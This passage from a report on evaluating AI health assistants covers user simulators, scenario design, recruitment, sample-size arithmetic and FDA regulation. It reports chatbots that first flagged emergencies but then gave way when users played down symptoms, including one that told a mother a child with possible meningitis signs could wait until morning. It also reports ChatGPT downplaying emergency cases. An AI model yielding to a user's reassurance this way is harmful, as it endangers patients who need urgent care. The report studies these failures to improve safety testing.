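Training a simulator looks more promising. Gul and colleagues trained a small model, UserLM-2.0, on the users' side of real chatbot conversations, then rewarded it for covering its assigned task and for fooling a detector that they kept retraining. The model passed the naturalness test in 71.8% of conversations. Its conversations were both natural and faithful to the task 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

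These were general conversations, and the method would need changing for health. A conversation counted as valid only if it covered at least 80% of the task, which makes sense when the task is a list of things a user really asked for. But a medical case also contains facts that the patient would never think to type. A simulator trained to cover those facts would no longer make the mistake that testers need to see, which is leaving them out.

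Agreement between different simulators is also only weak evidence that they behave like people. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a model playing the doctor got between 29% and 31% of diagnoses right whether DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o or Claude played the patient, but all three could differ from people in the same way.

Developers could test the objection directly. The Oxford team has published its data, including the scenarios, and anyone can still run Llama 3. A developer with a new simulator could give it the ten scenarios, let it consult Llama 3, and check whether it succeeds and fails where the participants did. None of the health simulators described here has been tested this way, so the objection does not yet justify trusting simulated patients.

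### How much likeness each use needs

Some uses of simulated patients don't depend on predicting people's results.

| Use | What has to match real users |
|---|---|
| Finding a dangerous reply | The messages that led to it must be plausible |
| Checking that an update has fixed a known fault | The messages that exposed the fault must be plausible |
| Choosing between two versions of an assistant | The better version in simulation must also be better with people |
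| Estimating how often users decide badly | The rate of bad decisions must be close to people's, scenario by scenario |

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to look for dangerous replies from three WhatsApp health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. Local experts compared the simulated users' personas with earlier conversations and asked for changes until they judged the personas representative. Some simulated users in India mixed Hindi with English or knew their long-term medicines only by colour and shape.

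The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the user downplayed the symptoms. In one conversation, a child with an ear infection had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, possible signs of meningitis. The mother said it was late, and the chatbot agreed that she could take the child to the clinic in the morning.

That reply would be dangerous even if only one mother in a thousand wrote such a message, so the developers can fix the fault without knowing how common it is. (Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, but anyone can judge this example for themselves.) But if a test with simulated users produces no dangerous replies, the assistant may still be unsafe, because the simulated users may have been too cooperative to expose its faults.

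Choosing between two versions of an assistant takes more evidence. For example, version A might ask four questions at once and version B only one. Simulated patients might answer all four and do better with A, while people skip three and do better with B. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants on a wide range of tasks in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it.

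The most demanding use of simulated users is estimating how often real users decide badly. The simulator would have to come close to people's results for under-triage and over-triage separately, on scenarios its developers hadn't used to adjust it. A match would support estimates for similar cases and people. If the participants were all fluent English speakers, a match would be weak evidence about the users in Mittal's study.

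The match might also not hold for a different assistant. Some evidence from customer service is encouraging, because the ranking of the simulators stayed largely the same when Zhou and colleagues switched the agent from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But if a health assistant asks many more questions, conversations with GPT-4o can't show how often people would answer, misunderstand or ignore them. A developer would then need new human conversations, even though this is the situation in which a simulator would save the most time.

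## How to design a safety test with varied real users

A developer who needs new conversations with people has to decide whom to recruit, what to ask them to do, and how many conversations are enough.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for involving people. It criticizes most AI evaluations for scoring single replies, assuming one "universal" user, and measuring a model's output instead of its effect on the reader. For example, a tester can tell from the text that a reply is reassuring, but has to observe the user to learn whether it kept them at home.

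Developers first need an experiment with real users to link some behaviour of a model to bad decisions. They can then check later versions for that behaviour automatically, without involving people in every test. For example, if people kept missing hospital advice in the third paragraph, a program could check where each new version puts that advice.

### The decision at risk

A safety test needs a more specific question than "Is the assistant safe?" A developer worried about cases like Daniel's could ask how often people who need emergency care decide to stay at home after using the assistant, which makes under-triage the main outcome to measure. The developer also needs to set a limit on over-triage, because otherwise an assistant that sends everyone to hospital would pass.

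The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical devices for something similar. Its 2016 human-factors guidance explains how to test whether the intended users can operate a device safely. The FDA wants makers to test every critical task, meaning one in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and to consider dangerous situations even if they are rare. For an assistant, the critical tasks might include reporting how fast a headache came on and finding the advice about going to hospital in a long reply.

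A narrow question leaves other dangers untested, such as wrong doses, and each needs its own test. If the question is too vague, the team usually finds out at the end, when it has twenty results and argues about which one counts. Bean and colleagues guarded against this by preregistering the Oxford experiment, recording their design, data collection and analysis plan in a registry beforehand.

### Scenarios that doctors agree on

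Bean and colleagues drafted their scenarios from official British clinical summaries, choosing common conditions that a patient could describe without medical terms. Seven doctors, with an average of 24 years' experience, then revised and checked them. The four who hadn't seen the answers listed the intended condition every time, so the texts were clear, at least to doctors.

This is slow and expensive, and it makes the cases less realistic, because many real problems aren't clear even to doctors. A developer could add some ambiguous cases and accept either of two neighbouring dispositions as correct, as the Mount Sinai team did.

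The Oxford scenarios were new, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. They are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Anyone testing a current assistant should write new scenarios and keep some secret.

Small trial runs, or pilots, show whether participants understand the task. The Oxford team ran three and changed its instructions as a result. It also rewrote the scenarios from the third person to the second, as in "You have a persistent headache". People may well be more careful when advising a stranger than when deciding for themselves.

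A pilot can also show that participants are pasting the scenario into the chat. The assistant then gets the whole case, so the study tests only the model. Showing the case as a short film would prevent this, though films cost more to make and change. Scenarios that nearly everyone in the control group gets right are also a problem, because they leave little room for an assistant to improve the results.

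### Something to compare with

A result such as "43% chose the right care" means little on its own. The comparison depends on what the developer wants to decide.

To learn whether the assistant improves on what people do now, the developer needs a control group that uses its usual methods, as in the Oxford study. A control group with no help would be too easy to outperform. To decide whether to release an update, the developer should compare it with the current version.

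Each extra group requires hundreds more responses. The Oxford team tested three models and a control, so it needed 2,400 responses. A developer testing one product and a control could use half as many.

The comparison fails if the control group uses AI too, which is likely now that search engines show AI summaries. Bean and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they had relied on each source, and any new test should do the same. Banning AI from the control group would give a clearer comparison, but fewer and fewer people look up symptoms without AI.

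### Whom to recruit

According to the FDA's guidance, users differ in unlimited ways, so testers should focus on differences that could change how people use the product, such as age, education or literacy, and sensory or physical impairments. For an AI health assistant, at least seven differences seem worth sampling.

| Difference | What it might change | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Health literacy | Which symptoms people mention, and whether they understand the reply | Measure it with a short task; recruit through clinics and adult-education classes |
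| Language | People may write in a second language or mix two | Let them use the language they would use at home |
| Age | Older people may be new to chatbots; teenagers may need an adult to take them to hospital | Set a minimum number for each age group |
| Disability | A screen reader may take a long time to reach the urgent sentence | Let people use their own equipment |
| Illness | Pain or tiredness may shorten messages; long-term patients may know a lot about their disease | Recruit people who have the condition |
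| AI experience | New users may type search terms; regular users may trust the answer too easily | Ask about it before the test |
| Asking for someone else | The user can't feel the symptoms | Write some scenarios about a child or a parent |

Illness and disability often go together. The FDA gives the example of diabetes, which can damage the eyesight and nerves of people who have to operate a diabetes device. An assistant for people with diabetes might be unreadable to some of them if only healthy volunteers had tested it.

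The Oxford team chose the size of its nationally representative sample to cover the main demographic groups. That is a sensible way to estimate an average, but it includes few people from small groups. If 2% of adults have a disability that makes typing hard, a perfectly representative sample of 1,298 would include about 26 of them, or six or seven in each of the study's four groups.

A sample can also match the country's population by age and sex and still leave people out. The Oxford participants had to speak English and had signed up to Prolific, a research website that people who struggle to read are unlikely to join.

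Alternatively, the developer can recruit extra people from small groups and then correct the average. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users but a quarter of the participants, and 25% of its members choose the right care, compared with 45% of everyone else. The raw average is 40%. Weighting each group by its true share of users raises this to 44%, the right figure for users as a whole. The developer should also publish the 25%, because the overall figure doesn't show how much worse the small group did.

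Recruiting varied users requires going to clinics, libraries and community groups, hiring interpreters, and paying participants properly for their time. Recruitment has failed if the group labelled "low health literacy" can read medical leaflets without difficulty, or if its members keep dropping out at the consent form. A form that requires a university education to understand will exclude the people the developer is trying to recruit.

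### Conversations without a script

Participants should then write whatever they like, for as long as they like. Suggested questions or a list of symptoms to tick would make the results easier to compare, but would also help participants decide what to ask and which symptoms to mention, which users normally have to do themselves.

The FDA has rules for this stage. Participants should use the product as naturally as possible, without help from the person running the test, and the maker's employees shouldn't take part except in rare cases. The test should use the final design. Researchers may ask people to think aloud while a product is still in development, but not in the final test, because people don't normally do that. If the surroundings could affect use, the test should imitate them, for example with dim lighting or distractions. A participant at a desk would have an easier time than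 Daniel, who was looking at his phone with one eye shut.

Free conversations take longer to analyse, and no two are alike. Message length gives a rough check on how realistic they are. Real health messages in the HealthChat-11K collection averaged about 18 words, so a test in which people typically write 100-word messages probably doesn't reflect real use.

Technical faults can also disrupt a test. During the Oxford experiment, the connection to the models timed out for some participants, and the team had to replace 98 people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups. A software error put another 13 people into more than one group. The team had planned for exactly 300 people in each group to complete two scenarios each. They changed this to 600 responses per group, with at most two from any person, and reported the change.

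Replacing the 98 was reasonable in a study of the models' advice. In a product, a reply that never arrives is also a safety problem, so a developer should count these failures separately instead of only removing them.

Dropouts need the same attention. In the Oxford study, 493 people started and didn't finish. Of these, 392 left during the opening questionnaire, before they had seen a scenario or an assistant, so the assistant can't have been the reason. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly, with 26 in the GPT-4o group, 30 in the Llama 3 group, 25 in the Command R+ group and 20 in the control group, and a statistical test showed no link between group and dropping out. If 80 people had dropped out of one assistant's group and 20 out of the control group, the comparison would have been hard to trust, because those who stayed might have been the people who got on well with the assistant.

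### Marking decisions and transcripts

The main score is whether each participant's decision matches the gold standard, with under-triage and over-triage counted separately. Participants can also rate how sure they are, as they did in the Oxford study, because someone who wrongly stays at home is probably more likely to ring a doctor the next morning if they have doubts.

The transcripts help to explain people's decisions, because the same decisions can have different causes. Suppose 100 people work through an emergency scenario and 40 decide to stay at home. If the assistant clearly told 30 of those 40 to go to hospital, the developer should work on how it presents urgent advice and find out why people reject it. If it told only five of them, the developer should look at what the assistant asked and how it judged the answers.

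The FDA also wants testers to record "close calls", in which a user makes a mistake but recovers before it causes harm. For example, a participant might choose self-care, then scroll back up and correctly change the answer to the emergency department. Testers should interview these participants after they finish all their scenarios, because asking earlier could change how they behave in the next one.

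Reading transcripts is slow, and Bean and colleagues examined only 30 closely. A language model can sort the rest, provided that clinicians also mark a sample and compare their marks with the model's. If two clinicians often disagree about whether the assistant's advice was clear, the marking rules need rewriting before anyone counts the results.

When a test exposes a fault, the FDA prefers a change to the design over a protective measure such as an alert, and prefers both to written warnings or training. A line stating that an assistant isn't for diagnosis is a written warning, so it is among the least preferred fixes. The FDA accepts better instructions as a fix only if further testing shows that they work.

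### How many people are enough

To compare two groups, a tester can estimate the number of responses needed in each with

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the share of right decisions and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

The Oxford participants chose the right disposition about 43% of the time, so 16*p*(1 − *p*) is 16 × 0.43 × 0.57, or about 3.92. Dividing this by the number of responses and taking the square root gives the smallest difference the test can reliably detect.

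| Responses per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 60 | 26 percentage points |
| 150 | 16 percentage points |
| 600 | 8 percentage points |
| 1,570 | 5 percentage points |

The Oxford experiment, with 600 responses per group, could detect a difference of about eight percentage points. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the sample has only 60 responses per group, so an assistant could make that subgroup's decisions 20 points worse and the harm could go undetected. A finding of no significant harm to older users may therefore mean only that the test included few older users.

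These figures assume that every response is independent. The Oxford team's main tests did too, although most participants gave two responses. Someone who does well on one scenario will probably do better than average on the next, so a second response from the same person adds less information than a response from someone new. If everyone gives two responses, the tester should multiply *n* by 1 + *r*, where *r* is the correlation between them. For example, if *r* were 0.2 (an invented value), 600 responses would give as much information as 500 independent ones, and the detectable difference would grow from 8.1 to 8.9 points.

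That correction is small, but it grows with the number of scenarios per person. If each participant worked through ten, the multiplier would be 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and 600 responses would be equivalent to only about 214 independent ones.

More participants can't make up for too few scenarios. A test with ten scenarios and 600 responses collects about 60 responses per scenario but covers only ten medical problems.

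A developer who checks the results for seven groups of users, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent. Showing that an assistant helps one kind of user more than another also takes more people than showing that it helps overall. If each kind makes up half of the sample, detecting a difference between them takes four times as many people as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. The developer should therefore choose one or two groups in advance for a proper comparison, and treat unexpected results in the others as reasons to run another test.

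Paying participants is a small part of the cost of a test, at least when they are easy to recruit. The Oxford team paid its participants about £2,900 in total, and paying the 98 people it had to replace at the same rate would add roughly £220. Doctors, researchers and software cost more than that, and finding people who don't sign up for online studies would too.

The FDA's human-factors guidance recommends far fewer people, generally at least 15 from each distinct group of users. These tests are meant to find problems, not measure how common they are. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will run into it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 14%.

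According to slides on the FDA's reasoning, published by the National Academies, a test with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of people, but 45 to 90 participants, questioned closely afterwards, have a "decent chance" of exposing critical errors. A test of this smaller size suits the early stages of an assistant's development, when the developer can still change the design cheaply. It can't establish that the assistant is better than a search engine.

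### Failures too rare to see

In the Boston clinic study, no physician had to stop a conversation with any of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of conversations being dangerous enough to stop. At a 3% rate, 98 conversations would include no dangerous ones about 5% of the time (0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05).

As a rule of thumb, if a test has no failures in *n* independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A test therefore needs about 300 conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

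The test also needs enough conversations in which the failure could occur. If one in a thousand people with a headache has a brain bleed, 3,000 headache conversations will include about three bleeds. Even a perfect record would show very little about what the assistant does for someone like Daniel. Including 300 bleeds would take about 300,000 headache conversations, and the developer would have to find out what happened to each person.

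Scenarios are much more efficient for testing emergencies, because the tester can make every case one. Testers can also ask people who have recovered from an emergency to describe their first symptoms in the words they would have typed at the time. Their memories will have changed since the diagnosis, so their accounts are more useful for improving scenarios than for measuring a rate.

### From scenarios to release

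Researchers can't ethically give an untested assistant to people with real emergencies to see whether they seek care. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after assistants succeed in scenario experiments. Before the scenario experiments, researchers can use simulated users to screen for dangerous replies.

Testing with scenarios carries small risks for participants. A participant may remember bad advice and follow it a year later, so testers should explain the right answer before people leave. They should also tell participants beforehand that they will read about illness, and let them stop without losing their payment.

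In **supervised use**, the next stage, people bring their own problems while a clinician watches and can step in. The clinician needs written rules for when to step in, and the developer needs a rule for when to end the study. Supervision changes how people behave and removes the most serious cases, as it did in Boston, so a good result justifies a cautious next stage but not a general release.

In a **monitored release**, the developer gives the assistant to a limited number of people, if possible chosen at random from those who want it, and contacts all of them afterwards. Participants need to know that they are in a study and whom to call if they get worse. If under-triage exceeds a limit set in advance, the developer withdraws the assistant. Without such a limit, a company that has already announced the product will be tempted to explain away each bad case.

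Deciding which groups to exclude for their own protection is hard. The Boston team understandably excluded pregnant patients, but pregnant women will use a released assistant even if nobody has tested it with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users in research that could harm vulnerable people, such as teenagers. But they also cite evidence that language models distort and oversimplify marginalised groups, so simulation may work worst for some of the people it is meant to protect. Careful tests with willing participants from these groups, with more supervision and support, seem better than excluding or simulating them.

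Controlled studies also follow individuals. They would miss a slower change, such as clinics cutting their phone lines because patients have chatbots.

### After an update

The Mount Sinai researchers call for independent monitoring because the product keeps changing, according to DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026). A test result applies only to the version that people used, and some assistants change every few weeks.

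Repeating the full user test after every update would be impractical. A reasonable approach would be to run automatic checks on every update and repeat the user test only when a change could affect what people type or how they read the answer, such as a new underlying model, a new screen layout, a new language or a different number of follow-up questions. Correcting one drug dose would need only the automatic checks.

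Testing an update also requires a large sample. To show that decisions are no more than five percentage points worse with the new version, the developer needs about 1,570 responses for each version, assuming the two are equally good. A smaller test might find no significant difference even if the new version is noticeably more dangerous.

Developers should record which version each participant used. They should run a new test if they can't match the tested version to the one people now use, or if they keep getting complaints about a fault that the test missed.

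### What regulators and developers do now

American rules are unsettled. On 6 January 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health opened, the FDA revised two guidance documents on software and wellness products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not ask for public comment, which was unusual for such large changes.

Software that helps with medical decisions can escape regulation as a medical device only if it advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (reissued 29 January 2026) states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

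That seems to cover a chatbot that tells Daniel whether to go to hospital. But the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA is keeping older policies of not enforcing the rules for some low-risk software. Whether a product counts as a device also depends on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI and Microsoft both say theirs aren't for diagnosis or treatment. DHInsights reports that the January changes didn't directly address consumer chatbots.

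The other document lets more products count as general wellness products, which don't need the FDA's review. Such a product is allowed to suggest that a user see a professional about a reading, but not to call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and a user test could show whether it does. They also question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

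The FDA hasn't applied its human-factors rules to these assistants. As of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August. It contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The law firm Katten reports that the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how clinically important its output is. The agency would also assess a device's competence using a process loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmarks first and "clinical confirmation" afterwards. Whether this would include tests with ordinary users depends on what the agency means by that term. A study of doctors using the software would provide little evidence about patients using it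 alone at home.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA plans to develop a policy. Nothing in the discussion paper binds developers yet.

Whether European and British medical device law applies also depends on what the maker intends the product to do. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce the risk of user error and to consider users' knowledge, education and physical condition. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply, and the regulator publishes human-factors guidance. Neither law prescribes a user test specifically for chatbots, and a general assistant that its developer doesn't present as medical may fall outside both.

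Developers publish much more about their models than about their users' decisions. OpenAI's HealthBench scores replies, and Microsoft's study in *Science* used simulated patients. Google has published the most research with real people, but that research measured satisfaction, diagnoses and how well a chatbot prepares patients for a visit. None of the three companies appears to have published a test of whether people using its current consumer assistant choose the right level of care.

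### Would mandatory tests delay useful tools?

Some people can't get or afford a doctor's appointment, and a good assistant might tell them right away that they need to go to hospital. If a regulator holds it back for a year, some of them may come to harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment, though it adds that rules can be badly calibrated "in either direction" and supports the FDA's aim of making these products safe and effective. The models in a test can also be out of date by the time its results appear, as they were in the Oxford experiment.

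A user test can take less than a year. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks, though preparing the scenarios, running the pilots and getting ethical approval took more time. A large developer can recruit faster than a university and run the test while its engineers finish the product.

The argument about delay also holds only if the assistant helps people, which the test would measure. In the Oxford study, assistant users chose the right care no more often than people using their normal methods. If that were still true, a two-month delay would do patients little harm, while releasing an assistant that made people slightly worse at recognising emergencies could harm many of its millions of users.

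American groups representing healthcare providers want developers to test their own AI tools, arguing that developers are best equipped to do so and should be responsible for the tools' safety, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, but their argument is reasonable, since a doctor may not know that a patient used a chatbot. Because developers benefit from passing their own tests, a regulator should at least require them to register the test plan and publish the results.

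The objection is strongest against a rule requiring a full user test for every update. Developers might then put off fixing known faults, and small companies might give up. A better rule would require the test before a company first offers help with deciding where to get care, and again after major changes, but would let urgent safety fixes go out immediately. Developers could test assistants that people already use without withdrawing them.
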